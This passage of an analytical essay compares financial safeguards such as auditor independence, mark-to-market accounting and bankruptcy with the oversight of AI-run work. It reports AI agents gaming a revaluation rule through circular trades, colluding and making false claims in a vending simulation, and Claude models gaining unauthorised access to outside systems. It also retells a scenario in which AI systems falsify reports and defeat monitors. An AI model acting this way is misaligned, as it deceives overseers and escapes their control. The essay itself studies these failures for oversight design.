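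Anthropic has a better excuse for secrecy than the mortgage banks had. Publishing the faults in a pool of loans would mainly have hurt its sellers, whereas publishing a faster way to do AI research could speed up the development that the evaluators worry about. But the public cannot judge whether a particular redaction was necessary, and has to trust METR on that.

Evaluators depend less on a company's account if they collect evidence themselves. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October, it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had done a similar exercise at OpenAI. The evaluators found new weaknesses in both exercises.

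### AI judges that share the errors

Independent funding and full access would not remove the errors that evaluators share with developers. These errors matter more when AI systems do the evaluating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may well notice a gap in the argument, but it is poorly suited to finding a flaw that all Claude models share.

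AI judges are known to favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), three language models summarised news articles and scored the summaries. The models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained the two weaker models to recognise their own writing, and the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own writing.

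Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same bias. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. All six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task, yet they preferred their own output to better human work. A company that lets an AI manager choose between human and AI work may therefore replace the better worker and record the change as an improvement.

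Using a different company's model as the judge only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too.

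Shared errors limit what a company gains by adding judges. Suppose each of three judges misses 10 per cent of bad reports. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 per cent of bad reports get past all three. Now suppose each judge still misses 10 per cent, but 6 per cent of bad reports are of a type that no judge can recognise, and only the remaining mistakes are independent. About 6 per cent of bad reports then get past all three judges, sixty times as many as before, and a hundred judges would do hardly any better.

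Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers of oversight for AI in finance: controls beside each model, controls across the firm, software agents that regulators run, and independent audits. They want the components to differ, and note that financial firms depend heavily on models from a few vendors. If one vendor's model ran in all four layers, every layer could miss the same error in a report, and that error could also occur at many firms at once.

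### A trial with pollution auditors

The best evidence that rules can make evaluators more independent comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors to measure the factories' emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. This arrangement encourages the kind of collusion between a factory and its auditors that Christiano imagined in the 2021 story.

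*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of another system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, auditors were assigned to plants by lottery and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at some randomly chosen plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

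The lottery and the central pool brought V in the inequality close to zero, because an auditor could no longer win future business by pleasing a plant. The repeat visits raised p, and the bonus for accuracy raised R.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

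The trial tested the rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each rule contributed. It is also mainly evidence about financial dependence, because the auditors took their own readings from the chimney and did not need the plant's records, and the law already limited how much smoke was allowed.

### Which rules could apply to AI

The central pool is the easiest rule to copy, and Anthropic already says it would prefer one. Developers could pay a levy based on revenue, and a body outside their control could set the fees and pay the evaluators. A lottery would be harder to arrange for the most advanced models. If only two or three organisations can assess them, a developer will keep being assigned the same ones and has reason to stay friendly with all of them. A lottery would work better for ordinary agents that handle customer service or compliance, because many firms could learn to audit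 those.

Repeat measurements could be more reliable for AI than they were for factories. A factory's smoke varies from day to day, but a second evaluator can give the same cases to the same version of a model, as long as the developer keeps that version available. A bonus for accuracy is harder to arrange because it requires a correct answer to compare with the evaluator's, and for a rare catastrophe there may be none for years. The bonus could instead reward smaller findings that someone can confirm, such as weaknesses in a monitoring system.

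Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close. Сизов reports that Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority, whereas METR can only publish an unfavorable report and hope that somebody acts on it.

### Cheap judges and known answers

The shortage of qualified evaluators would matter less if AI systems did most of the evaluating, because they cost little and can read far more than a human team. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time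 work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the four known incidents was a useful but small test of the search. A reviewer that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. All four also happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, so they are a poor guide to how well Claude would spot other kinds of trouble. An earlier AI search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered that set while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so even a modest outside review helped expose a gap in a very large automated one.

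A company can test its AI judges more thoroughly by hiding faulty work among the real cases. A judge that catches all of 300 planted faults probably misses fewer than one in a hundred of that kind. This is an advantage over finance, where nobody could send Moody's hundreds of new securities whose fate was already known. The test also works when the judge and the agent share a model, because a shared blind spot will lower the judge's score if some of the planted faults fall within it. But the people who choose the faults may overlook an important kind. Bankers putting together a collection of bad CDOs in 2005 would probably have left out the ones that would fail only if house prices fell across the country.

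Cheap judges also make it easier for sellers to shop for a favorable verdict. Banks, by contrast, could choose among only three large rating agencies. If ten equally good judges differ only by random noise, a seller who tries them all and publishes the highest score gains about one and a half standard deviations of that noise on average. A buyer can prevent this by naming the judge before the seller has seen any scores and by keeping the test cases secret so the seller cannot tailor the product to them.

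## How market prices expose losses, and where AI-run work lacks them

A market price can partly replace an evaluator. Traders who think an asset is bad can refuse to buy it or bet against it, and the seller can't stop them. Under *mark-to-market* accounting, a firm values its holdings at current market prices, so it has to record a loss when prices fall, even if it hasn't sold anything.

### From a lower price to a closed position

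Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds with $10 million of its own money and $90 million from a lender. The lender requires the fund's own money, its equity, to be at least 10 per cent of the bonds' value. Bad news then lowers the bonds' price by 4 per cent. The fund still owes $90 million, but its bonds are now worth $96 million, so it books a loss of $4 million even though it has sold nothing.

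The lender now makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral. Ten per cent of $96 million is $9.6 million, so the fund has to find another $3.6 million in cash. If it has no cash, it can sell $36 million of bonds and use the proceeds to repay debt.

| | Bonds ($ million) | Debt ($ million) | Equity ($ million) | Equity as share of bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
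| After the price falls | 96 | 90 | 6 | 6.25% |
| After the fund sells bonds | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |

If the fund does neither, the lender can sell all the bonds. The lender then recovers its $90 million, and the fund's investors get the remaining $6 million. The lender has good reason to act quickly because it will lose money if the bonds fall below $90 million. A fund that recorded the same bonds at cost would still report equity of $10 million, and a lender who relied on its accounts would not ask for anything.

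Mark-to-market would also have caused trouble for Foster and Young's talentless fund manager, Oz. If the chance that the options he had sold would pay out rose from 10 to 30 per cent during the year, their value would rise from $11 million to about $33 million, and the fund's value would fall from $100 million to about $78 million. Investors could then leave before the payout. They would get no warning of a disaster that nobody saw coming, because a price reflects only what traders believe, and before 2007 most buyers of AAA-rated CDO slices believed the ratings.

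### Silicon Valley Bank

Banks mark only some of their assets to market. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served American technology start-ups, failed in March 2023. Over the previous year, it had lost billions of dollars on bonds that it still carried at cost.

According to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, SVB's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised. SVB put much of that money into long-term, government-backed mortgage bonds. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but they paid fixed interest, so they lost value when interest rates rose and new bonds paid more.

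American accounting rules let a bank carry a bond at cost if it intends and is able to hold the bond to maturity. An owner who waits will be paid in full, so a fall in the price may not matter. At the end of 2022 SVB's parent held about $91 billion of such bonds. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would lower their value by about 6.2 per cent, or $5.6 billion. A rise of two and three-quarter points would lower it by about $15.5 billion, which was all of the bank's equity. The Federal Reserve raised its own rate by more than four points in 2022, although long-term rates rose less. The rule also made it hard for SVB to reduce the risk gradually, since a bank that sells some of these bonds generally has to revalue all the others at market prices.

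SVB did show a smaller group of bonds at market value, because it was free to sell them at any time. But it had chosen, as the rules allowed, to leave the losses on them out of its regulatory capital, the cushion that supervisors check. These bonds had cost $28.6 billion and were worth $26.1 billion. The Federal Reserve calculated that counting the loss would have lowered SVB's main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent. That was still slightly above the average for large American banks, so counting these losses alone would probably not have alarmed anyone.

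The losses on the bonds held at cost were not secret either. Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that SVB reported the market value of those bonds to regulators every quarter. Some investors paid attention, and the company's share price fell through 2022. From April of that year, more traders bet against it. Yet on 1 March 2023, twelve stock analysts rated the shares a "buy", eleven a "hold" and one a "sell", and Moody's had not changed SVB's rating since 2007.

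About 94 per cent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, and the depositors eventually did what the lender does in the example. On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. The next day customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and by close of business the bank's cash balance was minus $958 million, Fortune (2023) reported. SVB expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, but California's regulator closed it that morning. Together, the two days' withdrawals would have come to about 85 per cent of deposits, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. By comparison, depositors withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days before it failed in 2008. After SVB was closed, the authorities protected even its uninsured depositors.

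The fund in the example had to find $3.6 million after the price fell slightly. SVB's depositors left their money in the bank for a year while the losses grew, and then nearly all of them wanted it back at once.

### Values that come from a model

Some assets trade so rarely that they have no current price, so a firm has to estimate their value with a model and choose the assumptions. Suppose an asset pays $10 million a year for ever. If the firm discounts future payments at 8 per cent a year, the asset is worth 10/0.08, or $125 million. At 10 per cent it is worth $100 million. A firm with $20 million of equity at the higher value would appear insolvent at the lower one. The people who choose the assumptions may have bonuses that depend on the result.

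SVB changed its assumptions in this way when it measured its own risk. It had a limit on how much a change in interest rates could hurt it, and had broken that limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, management responded to the breach by changing the model's assumption about how long deposits would stay. SVB still held the same bonds. It also kept failing its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and switched to less cautious assumptions for those too.

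According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), supervisors told the bank in November 2022 that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable and had given it a false sense of safety. An AI agent that chose the assumptions for valuing its own loans would have the same opportunity to make its position look safer than it was, and could try thousands of combinations in an afternoon.

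### When revaluation makes a crisis worse

Critics of mark-to-market argue that in a panic, a price mainly reflects how badly the holders need cash, and that forcing firms to use that price makes the panic worse. The fund in the example met its margin call by selling $36 million of bonds. If many funds hold the same bonds, their sales lower the price again and cause more margin calls.

Suppose that each fall in the price leads to forced sales, which lower the price further by a fraction m of that fall. An initial fall of x then becomes

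x + mx + m²x + … = x/(1 − m).

A 4 per cent fall becomes 8 per cent if m is one half, and 16 per cent if m is three quarters. If m is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until someone who doesn't depend on borrowed money buys.

The mortgage bonds of 2008 support the critics of valuing assets at market prices. Ospina and Uhlig found that the AAA-rated ones lost little in the end, so a firm that had to value them at panic prices recorded losses that mostly never came. SVB supports the other side, because its bonds were also safe, but the rule that let it ignore their market price allowed the problem to grow for a year.

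The two cases are easier to reconcile if the right way to value a bond depends on how soon its owner may have to sell it. A pension fund that owes nothing for twenty years can hold a bond until it matures. A bank whose depositors can withdraw their money at any time may have to sell before then, so the market price was the relevant one for SVB.

American regulators have moved only part of the way towards market values. In 2023 they proposed that every bank with more than $100 billion in assets should count losses on the bonds it is free to sell. *CRS Examines How Basel III Would Change the Capital Treatment*, a summary of work by the Congressional Research Service, reports that this would have raised the number of banks under the rule from nine to 36. But the proposal left out bonds held to maturity, which made up over half of banks' unrealised losses. According to the Congressional Research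 Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2*, subtracting the losses the proposal did cover from capital at the end of 2022 would have brought some large banks close to losing their well-capitalised status.

### Customers, cash and work without a price

Customers and cash are two checks on an AI-run firm that sells on a market, and neither requires a valuation. In the coffee simulation of Sugiura and colleagues, shoppers who find one retailer sold out go to the other. When an invoice is more than 30 days overdue, the simulator takes the money from the debtor, and a debtor that can't pay goes bankrupt, however highly it values its beans.

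The cash check can take a long time to work. A roaster that did nothing lost $2,806 in 90 days. At that rate, its $7,000 in starting cash would have lasted more than seven months. A real company with generous investors can lose money for years. Cash is also a poor guide to hidden tail risk, because a firm that sells insurance against a crash has plenty of cash until the crash. Customers can miss this risk too, since they know whether their coffee arrived but can't see whether the roaster would survive a bad harvest.

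Publicly traded companies face a third check. Investors who studied SVB's accounts could bet against it and make money if they were right. Nobody can bet this way against a small private company, or against one department of a large one.

Work done inside an organisation often has no outside price. Nobody buys the reviews that a compliance agent writes, so nobody can offer less for bad ones. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on AI safety, gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail without a message, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have just as much trouble as before. The market still exposes the problem after a delay because unhappy customers can leave, but a compliance agent has no customers.

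A company could create a price for some internal work by asking an insurer to cover the fines that faulty reviews might cause. An insurer that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to read the files and to raise the premium if the reviews are poor. This should work for mistakes that happen often enough for the insurer to count them. For a very rare disaster, the insurer would have little more evidence than the company has.

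Losses in public functions are even harder to detect, although a few outside prices reflect them. If police recorded fewer burglaries while the real number rose, the price of burglary insurance would probably rise. But prices mainly reflect the concerns of people with money to spend. If an AI system wrongly refused benefits to thousands of poor families, hardly any price would change.

### A revaluation rule for coffee

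The designers of a simulation can supply the missing price themselves. Sugiura and colleagues did this with a rule that revalues every firm's inventory on the last day. If a product's market price is below what the firm paid for it, the simulator writes the inventory down to the market price. It also writes down money owed by firms that cannot pay.

The rule takes the market price from trades that are hard to fake. For roasted coffee it uses the median price of sales to retailers in the last 14 days, and for raw beans the median price of sales by farmers. It ignores trades between two firms that each sold to the other. Each product has a fixed price ceiling, which is used as the market price if there were no suitable sales.

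The circular trade in raw beans at $12,000 a kilogram gave each roaster a paper profit of about $11,993 a kilogram. If the market price of the beans is $7, the rule requires each roaster to write the beans down by the same amount, which erases the profit. When both roasters had a target for net income, the rule reduced the number of runs with inflated trades from six in twelve to one.

Two GPT-6 Astra agents then found a way around the rule. Before the end of the run, they stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold their stock of it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed. Each booked a profit and avoided a write-down. Owners of a bond that rarely trades can have a similar reason not to sell any, because a single sale at a low price may force them to revalue the rest.

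The sales to retailers were informative because a retailer that overpaid would lose money. Once the roasters stopped making those sales, the only prices left came from trades between two agents who both wanted the price to be high. Real auditors would find it harder to exclude such trades, because they don't have a record of every transaction, as the simulator does.

### Prices that people cannot read

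If AI systems do most of the trading, people may learn less even from an open-market price, although the price might contain more information than before. Brunnermeier argues that people can learn from a price only if they know roughly how other traders' information gets into it. Suppose the price of wheat rises by 10 per cent, and people know from experience that each 1 per cent means an expected shortage of 2 million tonnes. They can infer a shortage of 20 million tonnes. Now suppose that AI traders follow rules nobody understands, and that each 1 per cent could mean anything from half a million to 4 million tonnes. The shortage could then be anywhere from 5 million to 40 million tonnes. The price may also have risen because the AI traders changed their strategy, without any news about wheat.

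This could drive people out of the market. Someone who knows little about a company can normally rely on its share price to reflect some of what better-informed traders know. Brunnermeier expects that without this protection, less-informed traders would leave sooner and markets would break down more easily. People would also be less willing to buy after a sudden fall if they couldn't tell what had caused it, and fewer such buyers would mean a larger m in the formula for forced sales.

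Central banks would also have trouble using bond prices to learn what investors expect, because those prices already include investors' guesses about the central bank. To separate those guesses from investors' other expectations, the bank needs a model of how investors think. Brunnermeier suggests keeping a separate market without AI traders for slow, simple orders, so that people can still trade if the AI-dominated market fails. Splitting trading this way leaves each market with fewer buyers and sellers.

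Mark-to-market would still work in a basic form, because a lender can make a margin call without knowing why a price fell. People who use prices to find out what is wrong would lose more. If an AI-run company's shares fell by a third, an investor might not be able to tell whether the company's loans were failing or its rivals' trading programs had changed.

Brunnermeier describes a possible future and offers no measurements showing that prices have become harder to read. Traders have also coped for decades with hedge funds that keep their methods secret. AI makes it cheaper to gather facts about companies, which should make prices more accurate. Economists could test which effect is stronger, without having to understand any trader, by checking how well prices predict later profits and defaults as AI trading grows. For rare losses, though, they might have to wait decades for enough cases.

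### An economy that reports no losses

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes what could happen if AI systems controlled all the evidence of loss. At the start of the story, AI systems design, run, invest in and audit factories. People can no longer follow the details, so they judge by results. They still discover the first frauds in ordinary ways. For example, an AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when they try to withdraw the money.

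People respond sensibly by adding a large penalty in training for any fraud that comes to light later. They audit the auditors, put cameras in their offices and check each camera against a hundred others. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that might look suspicious next year. This works for a long time, and people become healthier and happier by every measure they have.

But the penalty applies only to fraud that someone discovers. An AI system can avoid the penalty by being honest or by making discovery impossible. Honesty is easier while people run the cameras and the audits. Later in the story, AI systems build the sensors, maintain the communications and enforce the rules, and their only real goal is that nobody reports a problem. A person who wants to know whether a factory makes widgets or weapons has to ask another AI system. Some AI auditors, trained to be sceptical, always report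 a problem but can never explain it in terms people understand, so people stop listening to warnings.

The systems for detecting problems finally break down "in a way that leaves no trace on any of our reports". Machines destroy sensors, replace the data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. The story assumes that AI is harder to align than Christiano expected, that society handles it better, and that the outcome is worse. Christiano put each at around the 10th to 20th percentile. Christiano also doubted that society would be so competent, and thought AI systems might instead commit fraud so openly and early that everything became a mess.

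In finance, hidden losses usually end in a visible crash because someone eventually asks for money. Madoff could put any number on a client's statement, but he didn't have enough cash when too many clients asked for it in 2008. Withdrawals by depositors likewise exposed SVB's losses on its bonds. The historical record may make this kind of exposure seem more reliable than it is, since it includes only the losses that people found. If interest rates had fallen again in late 2022, SVB's bonds would have recovered, and few people would now remember the risk it took.

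The collapse in Christiano's story is visible in one sense, because the people it kills or locks out must notice something. But they have no report that others would believe and no institution that could still act on it. In a bank run, by contrast, everyone learns of the loss at once, including the authorities.

### Whether people would repair the measures

One objection is that people notice bad measures and fix them. Around 1950, the mathematician George Dantzig used a new optimisation method to plan a diet. An early answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he changed the problem. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, but the company later changed it to learn from what users said they wanted.

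In both cases, somebody outside the system could easily see that the result was bad. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* discusses cases where nobody could. Lead in petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test revealed its harm to people, which appeared only after decades of large-scale use. The essay argues that training AI on human ratings creates such cases, because it removes the faults raters notice and leaves the rest. This is probably too pessimistic in general, since a method that removes most faults and hides a few may still leave people better off, depending on how bad the hidden ones are.

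At SVB, for example, supervisors noticed a problem but failed to fix it in time. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, the central bank's surveillance staff identified SVB as one of the banks with the highest unrealised losses on bonds held to maturity, and put its parent on a watch list in June 2022. Supervisors criticised its interest-rate model in November. They scheduled a full review of its interest-rate risk for May 2023, but the bank failed that March. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

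YouTube could fix its recommendation system slowly, because a system that annoys people this month can still be repaired next month, but bank supervisors who act too late can't try again. AI-run work includes both kinds of problem. If a chatbot gives poor advice, the company can correct it after the first complaints, but an AI system that manages a power grid might do its worst damage in the first hour.

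Christiano's story also requires more than a bad measure, because in its final stage the AI systems prevent people from repairing anything. Neither SVB's model nor YouTube's recommendation system could do that. If AI systems did not resist, people could still shut down the factories and find out what was in them, although in the story they take one apart and fail to understand what they find.

Asking for delivery is a simpler test than inspection because it doesn't require understanding. SVB's depositors could ask for their money without knowing what bond duration was. The owner of an AI-run warehouse can likewise order a hundred random items and see whether they arrive. As long as people regularly make such demands and receive the goods themselves, an AI system can't satisfy them with a false report. The test is much harder to apply to something like national defence, where nobody can ask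 for delivery before a war. The nearest substitute is a war game, and in one of the story's early failures, the drones let the enemy take a city while people received false messages that all was well.

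## What bankruptcy does, and whether anything similar removes failing AI systems

A firm that cannot pay its creditors when they demand their money usually goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy stops the firm from losing more, shares out what is left, often replaces the people in charge, and warns other firms.

Suppose a firm owes $90 million. Its business is worth $60 million if someone buys it whole, but only $40 million if creditors seize the machines and stock separately. Each creditor still wants to seize assets first, because the early ones will be paid in full. A bankruptcy court stops this by freezing the debts. It then supervises a sale and pays claims in a fixed order, starting with creditors who hold collateral and ending with shareholders, who often get nothing. If the business is sold whole, the creditors share $20 million more than they would if it were broken up.

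In a liquidation, a trustee takes over from the managers at once. In an American reorganisation, the managers usually stay at first, though creditors often push them out later. Banks have a separate procedure in which a regulator takes control, as at SVB. A failure can also teach competitors. At Barings, Leeson ran both trading and the office that recorded the trades, and the bank's collapse in 1995 gave every other bank a reason to separate the two jobs.

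### Betting near ruin

Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so the owners of a nearly bankrupt firm can gain from a desperate bet. Suppose a firm has $20 million and owes $30 million. It can close now, or put all its money into a venture that has a one-in-ten chance of returning $50 million and otherwise returns nothing.

| | Total ($ million) | Creditors ($ million) | Owners ($ million) |
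|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Bet succeeds | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Bet fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average result of the bet | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The bet loses $15 million on average, but the owners gain $2 million because the creditors lose $17 million. If the firm had $100 million and the same debts, its owners would bear the whole $15 million loss and turn the bet down.

In the 1980s, high interest rates made many American savings and loan associations insolvent. Depositors left their money in place because the government insured it, and some managers lent it to risky property ventures. Economists call this kind of risk-taking by insolvent firms gambling for resurrection. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

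An AI agent could learn the same habit if its score is the value of the owners' shares, which cannot fall below zero. Closing would then score 0 and the bet would score 2 on average. A developer can remove this incentive by subtracting unpaid debts from the score, so that closing scores −10 and the bet scores −25 on average. The developer can apply this penalty in training even though no court could collect it from shareholders. But the owners still gain from the bet and can instruct the agent to take it. A human manager might refuse in order to protect their career, while an agent's refusal would have to come from its training, as Claude Sonnet 5.5's did when its competitor in the coffee market proposed circular trades.

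### What survives when AI runs the firm

If AI agents make most of a company's decisions, a court can still freeze its debts and sell its warehouse, but replacing the agents is harder. A company that rents its model can only cancel the contract, and the model goes on ordering stock and setting prices for the developer's other customers. Whoever buys the bankrupt business may rent the same model again. A failed banker can also find another job, but can't work for many companies at once as the model can.

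Others also get a weaker warning. Suppose 1,000 similar firms use one model, and about ten of them would fail in a normal year. If a fault in the model raises the number to twenty, each failure looks like ordinary bad luck. Twenty failures are about three standard deviations above normal, which is good evidence of a problem, but nobody will notice the pattern unless someone records which model each failed firm used.

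The developer can go bankrupt too, possibly for reasons unrelated to how its model behaves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic has $750 billion in computing commitments. Some of its agreements require minimum payments even if demand is low. Anthropic warned investors that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and endanger its access to computers. A developer with a good model could therefore fail because it overestimated demand. Its creditors would want to sell the model, probably one of its most valuable assets, so even a faulty model could outlast its developer.

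Public bodies rarely go bankrupt. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. It estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging annual tax data, and billed many for debts they did not owe. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. It never ran short of money because it was bringing money in on the government's books. The government dropped the method after a court challenge, and in 2020 it agreed to repay about A$721 million to 373,000 people. Courts, elections and public inquiries can remove a bad system from a public office, but usually only after someone has shown that it is bad.

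### An agent that owns nothing

The threat of bankruptcy makes people careful only with what they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when someone can cause more harm than they can pay for. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident, ℓ the loss if one happens, and y the wealth of the person who might cause it. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises

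x + p(x)ℓ.

A person who must pay for any accident, and who doesn't mind risk, instead minimises

x + p(x)y,

because a court can take only y. If y is smaller than ℓ, the person takes too little care, and if y is small enough, none.

In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. A $5,000 precaution that cuts the chance of the accident from 20 to 10 per cent would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would reduce this person's own expected loss by only $3,000, so they will not buy it.

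A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care because careful people owe nothing. The same person can spend $5,000 on the precaution and avoid liability, or spend nothing and face a 20 per cent chance of losing $30,000. That is an expected loss of $6,000, so they buy the precaution. An AI agent has no wealth to lose, so neither rule gives it any reason to be careful.

The law currently holds the people and companies behind an AI agent responsible for its actions, rather than the agent itself. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. Developers can also be liable. In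 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). The law is less settled on how to divide blame between a developer and the company using its model.

These rules work only if the company can pay. A start-up with $30,000 in the bank can run agents for hundreds of clients, and a large company can put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. A business that needs few employees and little equipment may also have less for a court to seize. Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have money at stake and some control over the person causing the harm. For AI, the obvious candidate is the developer, which usually has more money than a small customer and is the only one that can retrain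 the model.

### Shutdown in a simulated market

In one simulation, AI agents can go out of business. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies Vending-Bench Arena, in which usually four agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The simulator shuts down any agent that fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agents buy stock, set prices, and can send each other money, goods and emails. They were told to run the business profitably but were neither encouraged nor forbidden to deceive.

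Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to fix prices or otherwise collude, or a factual claim that the simulator's records contradicted. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6, writing as "Charlie Downs", asked a competitor to join other operators in charging $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water.

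By this definition, 12.6 per cent of the emails were misaligned. Misaligned emails appeared in every run, and about 65 per cent of them made false factual claims. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the emails with the help of automatic checks against the records. AI judges from two other companies gave rates of 11.5 and 10.4 per cent.

An email had 1.58 times the odds of being misaligned when the sender's stock was low. If 12 per cent of an agent's emails were otherwise misaligned, that would raise the share to about 18 per cent. With the other two judges, the odds ratios were 1.36 and 1.31, and neither was statistically significant.

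An agent short of stock may still have plenty of cash, so it is not necessarily close to shutdown. Falling revenue is a somewhat better sign of financial trouble, and Li and colleagues found no link between it and misaligned emails. But they could test this on only 196 emails, and the result was compatible with the odds of misalignment being anywhere from about a quarter of normal to nearly two and a half times normal. The shutdown rule was also fairly mild, since an agent that did nothing could pay its fees for 250 days. Every run had the same rule, so the study can't be used to tell whether the threat of failure changed the agents' behaviour. Researchers could test this by removing the rule from half the runs and comparing what agents do when their cash is nearly gone. They would need to examine orders and prices as well as emails, because an agent can make a desperate bet without lying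 to anyone.

It is also unclear how many of the false claims were lies. Li and colleagues read summaries of the agents' reasoning and found clear misaligned intent in 33 of 218 cases, mostly involving collusion. The agent could have checked the facts in all 137 false claims about payments, and in 73 per cent of these cases it had read its bank records within the previous day. The agents may have been careless, but they were not simply too confused to act on what they wrote. They kept 57 per cent of the promises to transfer money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32 per cent of those in neutral emails.

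If failure removed the worst agents, the agents that survived until late in the year should have behaved better. Misaligned emails did become rarer, with the odds falling by about a tenth every 30 days. But the odds fell at almost the same rate within individual agents, so the removal of bad ones probably explains little of the decline. Models that earned more in a single-agent version of the simulation also did not send fewer misaligned emails, though a comparison of only 12 models could have missed a modest link between earnings and misaligned emails. If there is no link, a market that removes unprofitable models would leave about as much deception as before.

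### Withdrawing a model

A developer can remove a model from every customer at once, or never release it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

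This was better than bankruptcy in that OpenAI acted before any customer had lost money and kept the model out of every company that might have used it. But creditors can force a firm into bankruptcy against its owners' wishes, while a developer's customers can only stop buying. The decision was also relatively cheap for OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies already depend on would cost far more, and it would not compensate people the model had already harmed.

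In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more testing. It warns investors that doing so could hurt its competitive position and its relations with customers (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

### Insurance and its exclusions

An insurer could act earlier than creditors do, by refusing to cover a dangerous agent or charging so much that the company replaces it. Until recently, insurers mostly did neither. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary policies covered losses from AI because they did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". If a company's premium does not depend on its AI, choosing a safer agent saves it nothing on insurance.

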